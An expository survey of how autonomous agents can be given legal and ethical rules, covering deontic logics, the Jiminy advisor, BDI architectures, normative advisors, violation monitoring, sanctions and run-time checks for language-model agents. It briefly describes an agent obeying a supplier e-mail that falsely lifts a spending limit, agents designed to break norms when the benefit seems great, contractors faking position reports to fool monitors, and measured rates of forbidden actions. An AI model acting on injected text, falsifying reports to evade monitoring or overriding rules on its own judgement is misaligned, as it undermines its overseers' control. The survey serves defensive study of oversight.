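If a client talks about his divorce, only the ban applies. If he says he will attack his former wife, both rules apply, the exception defeats the ban, and the adviser may warn her. Here a new fact removes an earlier conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. The exception permits a warning but does not require one, so the adviser violates nothing by staying silent unless a separate rule imposes a duty to warn.

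A programmer could also write the exception into the ban ("must not disclose unless ..."). This works for one exception, but with ten exceptions from several laws, someone has to rewrite the ban after every change, and the program has to rule out all ten before it applies the ban.

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo added chains of fallback duties to this family of logics to handle duties already broken. The bank's chain would be "no leak ⊗ alert the regulator", where ⊗ means roughly "failing that". The second duty takes effect only if the facts show that the bank has broken the first. After a leak, the system derives the duty to alert the regulator. The rule against false alarms does not apply, because its condition is "no leak".

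Unlike a set of separate rules, the chain records which violation the alert responds to. It also treats the alert as at least a partial remedy for the leak. That is a judgement about the law, and customers whose data are now public may well disagree with it.

### Conflicts between sources

The list of priorities needs a basis. Lawyers commonly rank rules by the authority that issued them, by date or by how specific they are. These criteria can conflict. For instance, an old rule about hospitals takes priority over a newer rule about all employers if rules are ranked by how specific they are, but not if they are ranked by date.

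Ranking by authority works well for the contract that forbids a company to report an incident. Statute ranks above contract, so the company reports it. But "law above contract" is a dangerous rule to program without exceptions. Liao and colleagues cite the legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin's observation that if a higher authority permits something, a lower one can no longer prohibit it. A supplier might promise to sell a component to only one factory. The law allows him to sell it to anyone, so a program that applied Bulygin's principle to the contract would release him from his promise. People sign contracts largely to give up things the law allows them to do, so the programmer would have to mark which legal permissions the parties can waive.

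Van Binsbergen and colleagues acknowledge that eFLINT has no explicit mechanism for ranking norms. Its semantics still ranks powers above prohibitions, so the purchasing program's forbidden order created a duty to pay. That is the right result for the supplier, whose promise stands. The semantics also ranks prohibitions above permissions, because a single unmet precondition makes an act a violation, whoever permitted it. This wrongly prevents the adviser from lawfully warning the former wife unless the programmer has written the exception into the ban.

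In this language, if one act both creates and ends the same fact, such as an authorisation, the fact remains, which a lawyer might not expect. Van Binsbergen and colleagues suggest that a later language could represent permissions and prohibitions separately and rank them by authority, precedence or specificity.

### The Jiminy advisor

Unlike statute and contract, a machine's manufacturer and its user have no recognised order of precedence. Liao and colleagues designed the Jiminy advisor for such cases. It is a software component that recommends what a machine should do in an ethically sensitive situation. Each stakeholder supplies its own set of rules. Liao and colleagues reject both majority voting and a fixed order, such as always putting the law first, as ways to resolve conflicts between them.

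Their example is a smart speaker that picks up evidence of a serious danger to society. The manufacturer is a company registered in Norway.

- **The law** requires the device to comply with the law, and requires companies doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR.
- **The user** wants devices that collect data to protect privacy, and wants devices that learn of a grave danger to report it to the authorities.
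- **The manufacturer** wants the device to collect data without permission if it detects a danger. It also supplies the rule that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

The method is formal argumentation. A program combines facts and rules into arguments, each with a conclusion such as "report the threat". It then draws a graph in which an arrow from one argument to another means that the first defeats the second. The program accepts an argument if it rejects every argument that defeats it. A set of arguments that it can accept together is called an extension, and there may be several. If two extensions contain incompatible obligations, the stakeholders have a dilemma, and the advisor moves up a level.

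| Level | What the advisor considers | Result for the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each stakeholder's rules separately | Comply with the law; protect privacy; collect data without permission (one from each stakeholder, all in conflict) |
| 2 | All their arguments in one graph | Either collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy |
| 3 | All their rules in one set | Either comply with the law and the GDPR and report; or collect and report; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
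| 4 | Additional rules that rank the stakeholders | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report |

At level 3 the advisor can combine one party's rules with another's. The manufacturer's rule about registration and the law's rule about companies in Norway together produce a duty to comply with the GDPR, which neither set of rules produces alone. In this example, the new duty adds to the conflict. In a variant where the law has a permission not to protect privacy in place of the GDPR rule, level 3 resolves the conflict in favour of complying with the law and reporting the threat.

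Level 4 uses three ranking rules. If the device collects data, the law ranks above the manufacturer. If there is a danger, the law ranks above the user, and if there is none, the user ranks above the law. When there is a danger, the duty to report survives even though it came from the user, whom the law now outranks, because only the user's own privacy rule had defeated it and the law defeats that rule.

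The result depends heavily on a table, shared by all the stakeholders, that lists which obligations are incompatible. In the example, complying with the law is incompatible with protecting privacy, while complying with the GDPR is compatible with reporting what the speaker heard. A lawyer would probably dispute both entries. If the table had listed GDPR compliance and reporting as incompatible, level 4 would end in a tie under the paper's definitions, because the GDPR argument rests partly on a rule from the manufacturer, and nothing ranks the manufacturer above the user.

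Permissions are another weak point because the advisor treats them as exceptions, so a permission always defeats an obligation. The ranking at level 4 applies only between arguments of the same type. If the manufacturer entered a permission to ignore the GDPR, it would therefore defeat the legal duty, even though the law ranks above the manufacturer. The only protection is that the stakeholders' rules are public, so others can object.

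Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that the stakeholders have to foresee the sensitive situations and that the number of candidate extensions grows exponentially from level to level. A self-driving car might therefore have to act on the best recommendation available at a deadline. If level 4 ends in a tie, the paper does not settle whether the advisor should leave the choice to the machine or pass on part of the result. It works through the speaker example in full but reports no trial with a real device or real stakeholders.

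### Who sets the priorities

The paper takes the ranking rules as given and says only that their source depends on the domain. Someone must also judge whether the conditions in those rules are met, which is again the problem of qualification. In the example, the ranking of the law and the user depends on whether a conversation reveals a grave danger, but the danger is entered as a fact. Prakken, in *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law* (2016), argues that legal conflicts arise more often from different interpretations of norms than from competing norms. Ranking norms does not resolve conflicts over their interpretation.

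Prakken also doubts that logics with exceptions and priorities help autonomous systems much, because somebody has to program each exception in specific terms. In the American case Riggs v. Palmer, a grandson killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. The statute entitled him to it, but the court refused his claim, reasoning that nobody should profit from his own wrongdoing. A programmer could add that principle as an exception, but the system would still not classify inheriting from a man you have killed as profiting from wrongdoing unless someone programmed that too.

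Prakken wrote before large language models, and a current model could probably make that connection. The objection would still hold in a different form, because the outcome would then depend on the trained model's judgement about when the exception applies, and nobody can read that judgement in the rules.

A ranking settles how the machine will behave, but not the ethical disagreement. It is still useful, because people can read the order in advance and object to it. A user may believe that a speaker should never report its owner, and the rule that ranks the law above her when there is a danger overrides this view without refuting it. Liao and colleagues call the advisor's results "moral agreements", although they say they do not aim to solve the speaker's dilemma. The term fits cases where everybody's rules recommend the same act, but at level 4 the stakeholders have agreed, at most, to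 let somebody else decide.

Asking people for their own priorities may not produce an order either. Liao and colleagues cite research on cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians. People prefer such cars when they are pedestrians but would rather not buy one.

People often accept a decision they disagree with if they accept that a court or parliament has the right to make it. A legislature therefore has a better claim to rank the speaker's stakeholders than the manufacturer, which is one of them. In practice the manufacturer will probably configure the device, so a regulator would need access to both the ranking and the table of incompatible obligations, and the authority to order changes to either.

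## How an agent takes rules into account before acting

A purchasing program may have a full set of rules, with a ranking to settle every conflict between them, and still place a forbidden order because nothing makes it check the rules first. One way to prevent this is to make it impossible for the program to break them. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) gives the example of smart highways, where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles so they cannot deviate. At the other extreme, a machine would evaluate the moral and social consequences of each decision itself. Normative multi-agent systems usually fall between the two, with agents that can break a rule but can also work out beforehand whether an action would break one.

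### Beliefs, goals and a plan library

Many designs start from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning. The terms describe parts of a program and do not imply that it has a mind. Beliefs are the facts the program has stored about its surroundings, desires are goals it could pursue, and intentions are the plans it has started to carry out.

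The plans come from a library that a programmer has written. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues define a plan as a trigger, a condition and a series of steps. When an event occurs, the program finds the plans with a matching trigger and drops those whose condition does not hold. It selects one of the rest and carries out its steps, which can include calls to other plans.

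Suppose a warehouse is running out of air filters, and its purchasing program has three plans: order from the regular supplier, order from a faster and more expensive one, or ask the manager. A spending limit can affect the choice in two ways. The program can discard any plan that would exceed the limit, which is simple and predictable but leaves it without a plan if every option breaks some rule. Or it can keep all the plans and rank them, applying a penalty for each violation. It may then exceed the limit to keep a production line running, but somebody has to decide how large each penalty should be.

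Filtering and ranking only affect how the program responds to events it already has plans for, so they do not make it pay an invoice. For the program to pay, the duty has to become a new goal, which then triggers a plan.

### Checking a plan by simulating it

Meneguzzi and colleagues designed nu-BDI, a BDI agent that filters and ranks its options. They criticise earlier designs for removing whole plans from the library, because a plan is a template with blanks for places, people or amounts, and often only some ways of filling them break a rule.

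A norm in nu-BDI obliges or forbids an agent to perform an action or bring about a state. One condition activates the norm and another ends it, and the norm can also limit the values its variables may take. The paper uses the example of opiates to explain why norms need to cover both actions and states. A patient on prescribed morphine breaks no rule, but someone who reaches the same state with heroin does, because the law does not forbid the state itself.

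The main example is a flood. Area 1 is at high risk and areas 2 to 5 are not. The plan is to isolate area 1, evacuate everyone to a second area and send emergency services from a third, which must have a higher number than the second. Two norms apply:

- Nobody may evacuate people into an unsafe area.
- Once a high-risk area is empty, the agent must send emergency services to it from at most three areas away.

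Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the first step of the plan activates a ban that affects the second. A program that checked only the norms in force at the start would miss this. The nu-BDI agent therefore simulates each way of filling the blanks, step by step, and updates its beliefs and active norms after every action. Applied to the six possibilities, the definitions give these results:

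| Evacuate to | Send services from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to send services from nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Broken | Met |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Broken | Met |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Broken | Not met |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Respected | Met |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Respected | Not met |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Respected | Not met |

The only option that complies with both norms is to evacuate to area 3 and send services from area 4. But this would not send anyone, because the action "deploy" moves whichever emergency workers are in the area it names, and the only emergency worker in the example, Lee, is in area 3. The program can still perform the action on an area with no workers, and under the paper's definitions this fulfils the duty.

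A programmer could add a condition that the third area must have emergency workers. This leaves only the first option, which puts the evacuees in an unsafe area. The agent must then break the ban or abandon the plan. Meneguzzi and colleagues let the agent violate a norm if it could not otherwise reach its goal and the benefit is great enough.

The simulation assumes that every action succeeds and has only its intended effects. It also cannot always determine whether the agent will break a duty, because a later plan may still fulfil that duty before it expires. The agent therefore favours plans that fulfil duties during execution.

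### Turning duties into goals

In *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, Criado, Argente and colleagues use the third route, in which norms produce new desires. They object that BOID, an earlier architecture, covers only obligations and needs a programmer to enter them in advance. Another system, EMIL, can learn norms by observing other agents, but it obeys every norm it recognises.

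Their agent, n-BDI, takes a norm through four stages:

1. **Acquisition:** it adds the norm to its list, either because another agent has communicated it or because the behaviour of others suggests it. It also records a number between 0 and 1, which can express how reliable the source is.
2. **Activation:** when the norm's condition holds, it creates an instance for the current case.
3. **Decision:** it decides whether to comply.
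4. **Internalisation:** it turns each norm it has accepted into a desire, which influences the choice of plan.

The decision stage relies on a theory of coherence. The program builds a graph whose points are beliefs, desires, intentions and norms, joined by links with positive or negative weights. It then divides the points into an accepted set and a rejected set, choosing the division that satisfies links with the greatest total weight. A positive link is satisfied if both its ends are in the same set, and a negative link if they are in different sets.

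An agent's desires have strengths, and the strength of a desire for something plus the strength of the desire to avoid it may not exceed 1. Suppose the warehouse program has a desire of strength 0.7 to ship an uninspected pallet today, and a ban on shipping uninspected goods produces a desire of strength 0.5 not to ship it. The total is 1.2, so the program has to weaken at least one of the two desires.

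This may be a realistic model of how people treat social norms, but it is a poor basis for human control of an official system. A benefits program should not be able to reject a provision of the statute because the provision fits badly with the goal of closing files quickly. Learning norms by imitation is also risky, since a forklift might learn to ignore the speed limit by copying others that do. An organisation could keep the model's last stage, which turns duties into goals, and take the norms from an approved specification.

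### Normative advisors

Both architectures put the reasoning about norms inside the agent. Mohajeri Parizi (2024), in *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures*, moves this reasoning to a normative advisor, a separate agent that keeps the norms and informs other agents of their permissions, duties and violations. The advisor is a BDI agent with a norm reasoner in place of the usual store of beliefs. In the main implementation, the reasoner runs eFLINT. An agent can have several advisors, for instance one for a contract and one for a statute, and can add or drop them while it runs.

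The thesis illustrates this with the sale of a book. The buyer needs the book, considers 5 a fair price and has 10 to spend.

1. The seller sends the buyer a message with an item and a price.
2. The buyer's program qualifies the message as the legal act of making an offer and reports that act to its advisor. The advisor updates its norm base, so the buyer now has the power to accept.
3. The buyer checks that it needs the book, that the price is fair and that it has the money. It sends the seller an acceptance and waits.
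4. When the seller acknowledges the acceptance, the buyer reports the legal act of accepting.
5. The norm base now contains two duties, one for the buyer to pay and one for the seller to deliver. The advisor notifies the buyer of both.
6. The buyer adopts the goal of paying, pays, and reports the payment, which ends its duty. It records the delivery as something to expect, and reports it when the book arrives.

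The programmer has made a legal decision in step 4. In many legal systems an acceptance takes effect when it reaches the seller, whether or not the seller acknowledges it. The buyer could then briefly have a duty that its advisor does not show.

The specification also identifies each duty to pay by its buyer, seller and price, but not by the item. If a buyer purchases two books from the same seller for 5 each, the norm base contains only one duty to pay, and one payment ends it. No advisor would detect the missing duty, because it applies these same rules.

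Qualification can also take place in the norm specification. In a second fragment, a completed bank transfer from the buyer to the seller automatically counts as payment. The agent then only has to report the transfer, and a lawyer can find this rule in the same text as the other rules.

The advisor's basic script answers two kinds of message. If the agent asks whether an act is permitted, the advisor answers yes or no. If the agent reports an act, the advisor enters it in the norm base only if it is permitted, and otherwise replies with a failure message. This works for requests made before acting, but not for reports of acts that have already happened. If the purchasing program has sent an order above its limit, the supplier may be entitled to payment even though the advisor has no record of the order. eFLINT can record both the act and the violation, so the programmer needs a script that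 allows this.

The buyer can still ignore its advisor. It pays because its program contains a plan that responds to a duty to pay. The thesis does not specify what the buyer should do if it runs out of money, but suggests that it could return the book, borrow, or ask another agent to pay.

### One shared advisor or one for each agent

A group of agents can share an advisor, which keeps a single record of who owes what and gives every agent the same answer to the same question. However, the shared advisor needs reports of every legally relevant action they take. Mohajeri Parizi points out that central monitoring of a large system takes a lot of resources and that participants may want to keep their internal policies private.

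The thesis therefore gives each participant in a simulated data market its own advisor. David wants a result that takes two computations. Alice has both algorithms and Bob has the data, but they do not trust each other. Both trust Charlie, who has the computers. Bob sends Charlie the data, and Alice sends him the first algorithm. Charlie runs it on the data and sends the output to Alice, who runs the second algorithm and sends David the final result.

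Each advisor holds only its participant's part of the contract. For example, Bob's contains one duty, to send the data to Charlie, and David's contains one expectation, that Alice will send the result. All four participants run the same program, so modelling a different scenario requires new contracts but no new agents. Each recipient monitors the sender, because the recipient's advisor is the one that shows whether something is still due.

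When Mohajeri Parizi ran the model and plotted the duties over time, the advisors disagreed about when Alice's duty to give David the result began. It began at the start of the contract according to David's advisor, but only after Charlie had sent Alice his output according to hers. If Bob never sends the data, David is therefore waiting for Alice, who has no duty according to her own advisor. Whether she is responsible depends on whether she promised David the result whatever the others did, or promised only to do her own step. With a shared advisor, the parties would have had to settle this when they wrote the contract.

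Companies could combine the two arrangements by using a shared advisor for the contract and a private one for each company's own policies. The thesis demonstrates the market with a model and does not measure how quickly advisors respond.

### Agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It receives rewards for certain outcomes and gradually estimates which action in each situation leads to the most reward. The result is a large set of numbers rather than a library of plans that can be filtered.

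Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori placed a separate component, the normative supervisor, between a trained program and its actions. Before each move, the supervisor gives the rules and the current facts to a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, which handles exceptions to rules and priorities between them. The prover works out which actions comply. The supervisor removes the others, and the program takes the remaining action with the highest estimated value.

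The supervisor has been demonstrated on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The game awards points for eating ghosts, so a program trained to maximise its score learns to eat them. The vegan version adds a rule against this, which the supervisor can enforce without retraining the program. The game is an easy test in one respect because the software knows exactly where every ghost is.

If no action complies with the rules, the supervisor picks the least bad one, so it needs to measure how serious each violation is. If it only counted broken rules, a supervisor in a bank would treat a late letter and a leak of customer data as equal.

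A player that checks one move at a time may also make a series of permitted moves that leads to a position where every move breaks a rule. The nu-BDI agent can avoid this because it simulates the whole plan, but it needs to know what each action will do. A developer could instead penalise violations during training, so that the program learns to avoid such positions. The rule is then no longer separate from the program's estimates, so changing it means training the program again.

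### Rules in the prompt and rules in a checker

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the next step, such as searching a database, sending an e-mail or placing an order. The easiest way to give the agent rules is to write them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it responds. The model can then apply a phrase like "undue delay" to a case that no programmer foresaw. But the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rules, and it may respect a spending limit in a hundred orders and exceed it in the next. The model also receives incoming e-mails as text alongside the rules, so it may act on a supplier's claim that the manager has lifted the limit.

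A separate checker can stop the order after the model has proposed it. The surrounding software holds the order and sends it only if the checker confirms that it is permitted. Normative advisors could serve as the checker. Mohajeri Parizi suggests, as future work, that agents based on machine learning could use these advisors through the same interface that BDI agents use. The agents could query an advisor before acting, and the advisor could also notify them when a duty arises.

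The checker controls only the actions that pass through it. If the model writes to a supplier "we'll take 500 at that price", it may have placed an order without using the ordering function. To catch this, a component has to read outgoing e-mails and decide which are legal acts. That component will probably be another language model, which can misclassify messages. This can still happen when the model writes formal code, as the wrong classifications in *Know Your Limits* showed.

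Using both methods makes sense because a model that has the rules in its prompt will probably propose fewer orders that the checker has to refuse. A comparison of the methods should count the tasks that an agent completes without a violation, because an agent can comply perfectly by refusing every request, or complete every task by ignoring the limit.

High compliance rates can also be misleading. If an agent complies in 99% of orders and its violations are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of handling a hundred orders without a violation.

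### When the facts are wrong

A rule checker applies its rules to a description of the situation in the same way whether that description is true or false. The clearest demonstration in Mohajeri Parizi's thesis concerns imaginary military drones. The example is far from office work, but its rules are numerical, which makes it easy to see how the answer depends on the input.

In each of four city districts, a drone has six options, which combine a target with a heavy or light missile. Each option has one score for military advantage and another for civilian well-being. The advisor applies three tests based on international humanitarian law:

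- No other option offers the same military advantage with a better civilian score.
- The military score is not higher than the civilian score times a fixed coefficient, here 1.
- The product of the two scores is at least as high as for every other option.

The advisor found one lawful option in each of two districts, none in the third and two in the fourth. There, the drone chose the one with the greater military advantage. eFLINT was slow on these rules, so Mohajeri Parizi rewrote them in Prolog. This was possible because the drone's program did not depend on the advisor's language.

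The experimenters supplied all the scores, which included a random adjustment. In the fourth district, one lawful option scored 0.6 for military advantage and 0.75 for civilian well-being, and the other scored 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.45 for both options. If the first option had scored 0.74 for civilian well-being, only the second would have been lawful, and if it had scored 0.76, only the first. The advisor would have applied the law correctly in both cases. Mohajeri Parizi concludes that the main difficulty is evaluating the options, and leaves open whether a program could learn to produce such scores.

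The same problem arises in ordinary administration. If an agency's database has merged two people with the same name, a checker can apply the income limit correctly and still refuse someone who qualifies. Asking staff about uncertain facts helps only if the system treats those facts as uncertain, and it may have no reason to do so because a merged record looks like any other.

When a trained agent describes its own acts to its advisor, there is a further risk that an act it describes wrongly can pass the check. A second description from someone else offers some protection. In the data market, Charlie reports the arrival of Bob's data to his own advisor, so if a file never arrived, the two advisors' records would disagree. But if Bob sends the wrong file under the right name, both advisors record that he has done his duty.

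## Detecting violations and responding to them

Checks before an action miss some violations, such as Bob's wrong file, and an agent may also break a rule on purpose. An organisation therefore has to decide how to detect violations, how to respond to them, and which ones to make impossible.

### Four points at which to enforce a rule

In *Prototyping regulated systems* (2021), van Binsbergen divides enforcement into four kinds. Ex-ante enforcement prevents violations, either while programmers are building the software or while it runs. Ex-post enforcement responds to violations, either through mechanisms built into the system or through people outside it, such as auditors.

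Suppose a warehouse supervisor closes zone 7 so that a technician can repair a rack. A rule forbids robots to enter a closed zone.

| Kind | What goes in | What happens | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the design | A model of the robot's program, the map and the rule | Software searches for a possible run in which the robot enters a closed zone | A proof that there is none, or an example of one | The real robot or warehouse differs from the model |
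| Blocking at run time | The robot's next move and the list of closed zones | A controller compares the two | Permission or refusal | The list is out of date, or the robot moves without asking |
| Built-in response | Position reports and the rule | A monitor recognises the entry and triggers a response | An alarm, a recorded violation and a fine for the robot's owner | The monitor misses the entry, or the robot has already hit the technician |
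| Outside audit | Logs, camera footage and the rule | An auditor compares events with the rule | Findings and orders to change something | The audit comes late, or the logs are incomplete |

Checking the design requires access to the robot's program or a formal description of it. If the robot belongs to a contractor, the warehouse may have neither. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith add in *Monitoring norms* (2018) that a full check can take too much computation even when the program is available.

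Blocking has a less obvious gap when a robot is already in zone 7 as the supervisor closes it, because there is no entry to refuse. If the controller refuses every move that ends inside the zone, and the robot needs two moves to get out, it will be stuck next to the technician. The programmer has to add a duty to leave and a permission for the moves needed to do so.

An audit can find mistakes that the automated methods share. If the supervisor closes the zone with tape and forgets to update the list, the controller permits the entry and the monitor reports no violation, but an auditor who watches the footage will see the tape.

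The same software can often block violations and do part of the audit. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a checker that reaches the same decision about each action whether it runs before the action or on the record afterwards. Using one checker for both saves work, but an audit that reuses the controller's rules will repeat any mistake in them.

### From position reports to a verdict

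Norm monitoring means determining whether an agent is following a set of norms. The contractor's robot is a closed box to the warehouse, so the monitor can use only what it observes from outside. It works in four steps:

1. **Observation:** the monitor receives a stream of simple data, here the robot's coordinates and the time.
2. **Recognition:** it combines the data into an event that matters to somebody, such as "robot 12 entered zone 7 at 10:03".
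3. **Matching:** it looks for a norm that is active at that moment and covers the event.
4. **Verdict:** it reports that the robot has complied, that it has violated the norm, or that it is too early to tell.

In *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues show what information about a norm the monitor needs for the third step. In their framework, each norm has a condition that activates it, a state that an agent must reach or avoid, and a sanction. An obligation also has a deadline. In one example, taken from a game, a truck loses 500 points if it enters a forbidden area.

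Many monitors reach a verdict using a finite state machine, a diagram of possible situations with arrows for the events that lead from one to another. Closing zone 7 activates the ban on robots entering it. The verdict then stays open until either a robot enters, which changes it to "violated", or the zone reopens first, which changes it to "complied".

Whether a norm concerns a state or an action affects what counts as a violation. The robot that was already in zone 7 when the zone closed violates a ban on being there but not a ban on entering. According to Dastani and colleagues, research has concentrated on states, probably because recognising an action is harder than sensing where something is. They also found that most designs for normative systems assumed a monitor without implementing one.

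### Partial and false observations

Suppose the robots drive at up to two metres per second and report their positions every ten seconds. A robot can cut across an eight-metre corner of zone 7 in four seconds, between two reports, and the monitor may not be able to tell it from a robot that drove around the zone. Dastani and colleagues call a monitor partial if there are two different courses of events that it cannot distinguish.

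The warehouse could install a sensor at the edge of the zone. If that is too expensive, another option in the survey is to weaken the rule until the monitor can detect every violation. For example, it could detect every violation of a ban on staying in the zone for ten seconds or more, since at least one report would come from inside. But this ban would not protect the technician from a robot that drives straight through.

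Here the supervisor would do better to set a stricter rule that also closes a strip ten metres wide around the zone. A robot needs at least five seconds to cross the strip in each direction, so any robot that reaches the zone sends at least one report from inside the larger area. The monitor will still miss some robots that only cross the edge of the strip, but they are no danger to the technician.

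Reports can also be false. Van Binsbergen lists manipulation among the difficulties of monitoring, and a contractor who profits from the shortcut could program the robots to report positions outside the zone. Floor sensors would provide a second source, and the monitor can treat a disagreement between the two as an event, though somebody still has to find out which source is wrong. The survey gives a similar example from city traffic, where buses and sensors at junctions may provide conflicting information about congestion.

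Agents can monitor each other, as the participants in the data market did. The system then doesn't depend on a central monitor, whose failure would leave every violation undetected. But monitoring uses the agents' resources, and it may not be in their interest to report accurately. For example, two contractors could agree to overlook each other's shortcuts.

Even an accurate report does not settle who is to blame. The robot may have followed a map that the supervisor forgot to update, or a forklift driver may have pushed it into the zone.

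### When a penalty deters

An agent that weighs costs complies if the expected penalty is greater than what it gains from the violation:

p × F > g

Here p is the probability of detection, F is the penalty and g is the gain. Suppose the contractor gains €20 each time a robot takes the shortcut through zone 7, and the fine is €500. The contractor breaks even if the monitor detects 4% of the entries. The shortcut is unprofitable at 10%, where the expected fine is €50, but profitable at 3%, where it is €15.

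The size of the penalty therefore has to depend on how likely the monitor is to detect a violation. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a very large system may be unable to monitor everything and may have to accept a certain probability of detection, which affects the design of sanctions. If the warehouse detects only 1% of entries, the fine has to be higher than €2,000. The fine can't be raised indefinitely, because a contractor cannot pay more than it owns and a court may refuse to enforce a fine that is out of proportion to the harm.

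Dybalova and colleagues built agents that weigh sanctions in a similar way and, like the nu-BDI agent, break a norm if a goal is important enough. The programmer assigns a priority to each goal and to avoiding each sanction. The probability of detection doesn't affect the agents' decisions, because the framework checks every active norm against the recorded state.

The condition fails for an agent that loses nothing when it is penalised. The robot owns no money, and deducting 500 points from its score changes nothing if its program never uses the score. A programmer can include the penalty in the robot's calculations, but then the robot responds to the programmer's number, whether or not anyone collects a fine. Similarly, a threat in a language model's prompt may change what the model does, but the model loses nothing if somebody carries out the threat.

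A fine works if it falls on someone who can lose money and change the robot. If the contractor's robots enter the zone 1,000 times a year and the monitor detects 10% of the entries, the contractor gains €20,000 and pays €50,000 in fines. Software that keeps the robots out would be worth up to €30,000 a year to the contractor.

### Making a violation impossible

Regimentation means building a system so that forbidden acts are impossible. A locked gate stops every robot regardless of its program, and it protects the technician even if the monitor is broken. Alechina and colleagues describe a platform, AMELI, on which agents cannot violate norms, and another, 2OPL, on which the designer can choose for each norm whether to prevent violations or punish them.

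Regimentation is not always possible. Dybalova and colleagues give the example of motorway speed limits, which speed bumps cannot realistically enforce. Duties are especially hard to regiment because they require an action, such as a bank sending a file, and a barrier like a gate that stops a robot can only prevent actions. In van Binsbergen's model of banks that share customer data, when one bank does not send its data in time, the timeout alerts an enforcement program, which demands the data, and the bank then sends it.

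Even where regimentation is possible, it can do harm in an emergency. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a driverless taxi that speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical help. It also describes a robot guide dog that moves back when its owner tells it to cross on green, because a car is running the red light. If a fire made zone 7 the only way out of the warehouse, the gate would trap the robots and perhaps block people behind them.

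The rule may also be wrong. In another of their examples, a social media platform's ban on explicit images also covers videos that teach women to check themselves for breast cancer. Activists post such images anyway and accept being banned, which puts pressure on the platform to change the rule. If the software blocked such posts, activists could no longer protest in this way.

Slavkovik and colleagues warn that when an activity becomes digital, it is tempting to turn its norms into hard constraints, which can infringe people's basic rights and make society less safe. Their argument is strongest when the constraints apply to people. A robot has no right to protest, so the case for letting it break rules rests on emergencies and bad rules, which it must be able to recognise. A robot that mistakes dust for smoke might drive through zone 7 and hit the technician.

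When someone is inside a closed zone, a locked gate that a person can open is probably safer than a robot that may decide to go in. Missing a delivery deadline, by contrast, usually does little harm and is often justified, and no gate could prevent it.

### Four types of disobedience

If agents can break rules, the organisation needs to respond differently to different violations. Slavkovik and colleagues define disobedience as an intentional violation and distinguish four types:

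| Type | Example | Response | What the organisation may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Sanction | Its monitoring |
| Norm exception | A taxi speeds because of a medical emergency | Waiver | Nothing |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images and accept the consequences | Sanction and a record of the protest | The rule |
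| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter to the rich | Sanction and exclusion from the reform process | The sanctions |

Unintentional violations usually get a milder response, and they may show that the organisation needs to explain its rules better.

The proposed system separates monitoring, classification and response. For every event it observes, it opens a case and determines which norms applied and whether the agent broke any. If the agent offers a justification, the system checks it against the evidence and decides whether to waive the sanction. It then gives each remaining violation exactly one type and sends it to the procedure for that type. If new evidence later changes the type, the system records the change.

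The rules are also separate from the enforcement policy, which sets the sanctions and states when a justification counts. A waived violation therefore stays on record as a violation. This approach is more flexible than the Logical English system for cars, where an excuse counted only if someone had already written it as a permission. The enforcement policy still has to allow a waiver in the circumstances, but it can do so in general terms.

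Suppose a robot enters zone 7 and gives a fire as its reason. If the alarm log confirms the fire, the system records an exception. If the log shows no fire, the system treats the case as direct disobedience, the default when no other type fits. A robot with a faulty smoke detector would count as a deliberate offender unless someone corrected the case file and entered the fault as an excuse.

Only civil disobedience leads to a review of the rule itself. The violator has to act openly, explain what is wrong with the rule, present the violation as a protest and be ready to accept the sanction. Robots will rarely do all this. If the only escape route runs through zone 7 and robots receive forty waivers a year, the rule needs an exception, but the waivers don't trigger a review. A warehouse that adopted this design should treat repeated waivers as a reason to review the rule.

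The paper also models an activist's decision, using several reasons instead of the single gain in the deterrence condition. In its example, the reasons for open protest weigh 8 and the reasons against it weigh 3, so protest is acceptable. The reasons for obeying, which include avoiding a ban, weigh 4 and the reasons against it weigh 5, so obeying is unacceptable. If avoiding the ban weighed one point more, obeying would become acceptable, but protest would remain acceptable too. The weights are invented, but they illustrate why a somewhat heavier penalty may not stop someone who breaks a rule on principle.

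Slavkovik and colleagues did not build or test the system. They assume the organisation makes no mistakes and leave appeals for future work. This is a serious gap, because the classification depends on motives, which are hard to prove and easy to invent.

### Run-time rules for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents have mostly worked on blocking violations at run time. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or have the model reconsider its plan.

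The rules were tested on three kinds of agent. An agent controlling a robotic arm carried out some dangerous instructions in nine out of ten hazard categories without the rules, and none with them. However, its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54% with the rules in place. The rules also caught more than 90% of a coding agent's risky programs and prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios.

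Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show how well the software works when someone has foreseen the danger. Rules that a language model wrote did less well, catching about 71% of the hazards for the robotic arm and preventing violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios.

A policy in the prompt prevents many violations. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 carried out forbidden actions in more than 98% of the test cases meant to provoke them when it had no policy, and in 13 to 15% when it had one. A separate model trained to check the actions reduced the rate to about 8%.

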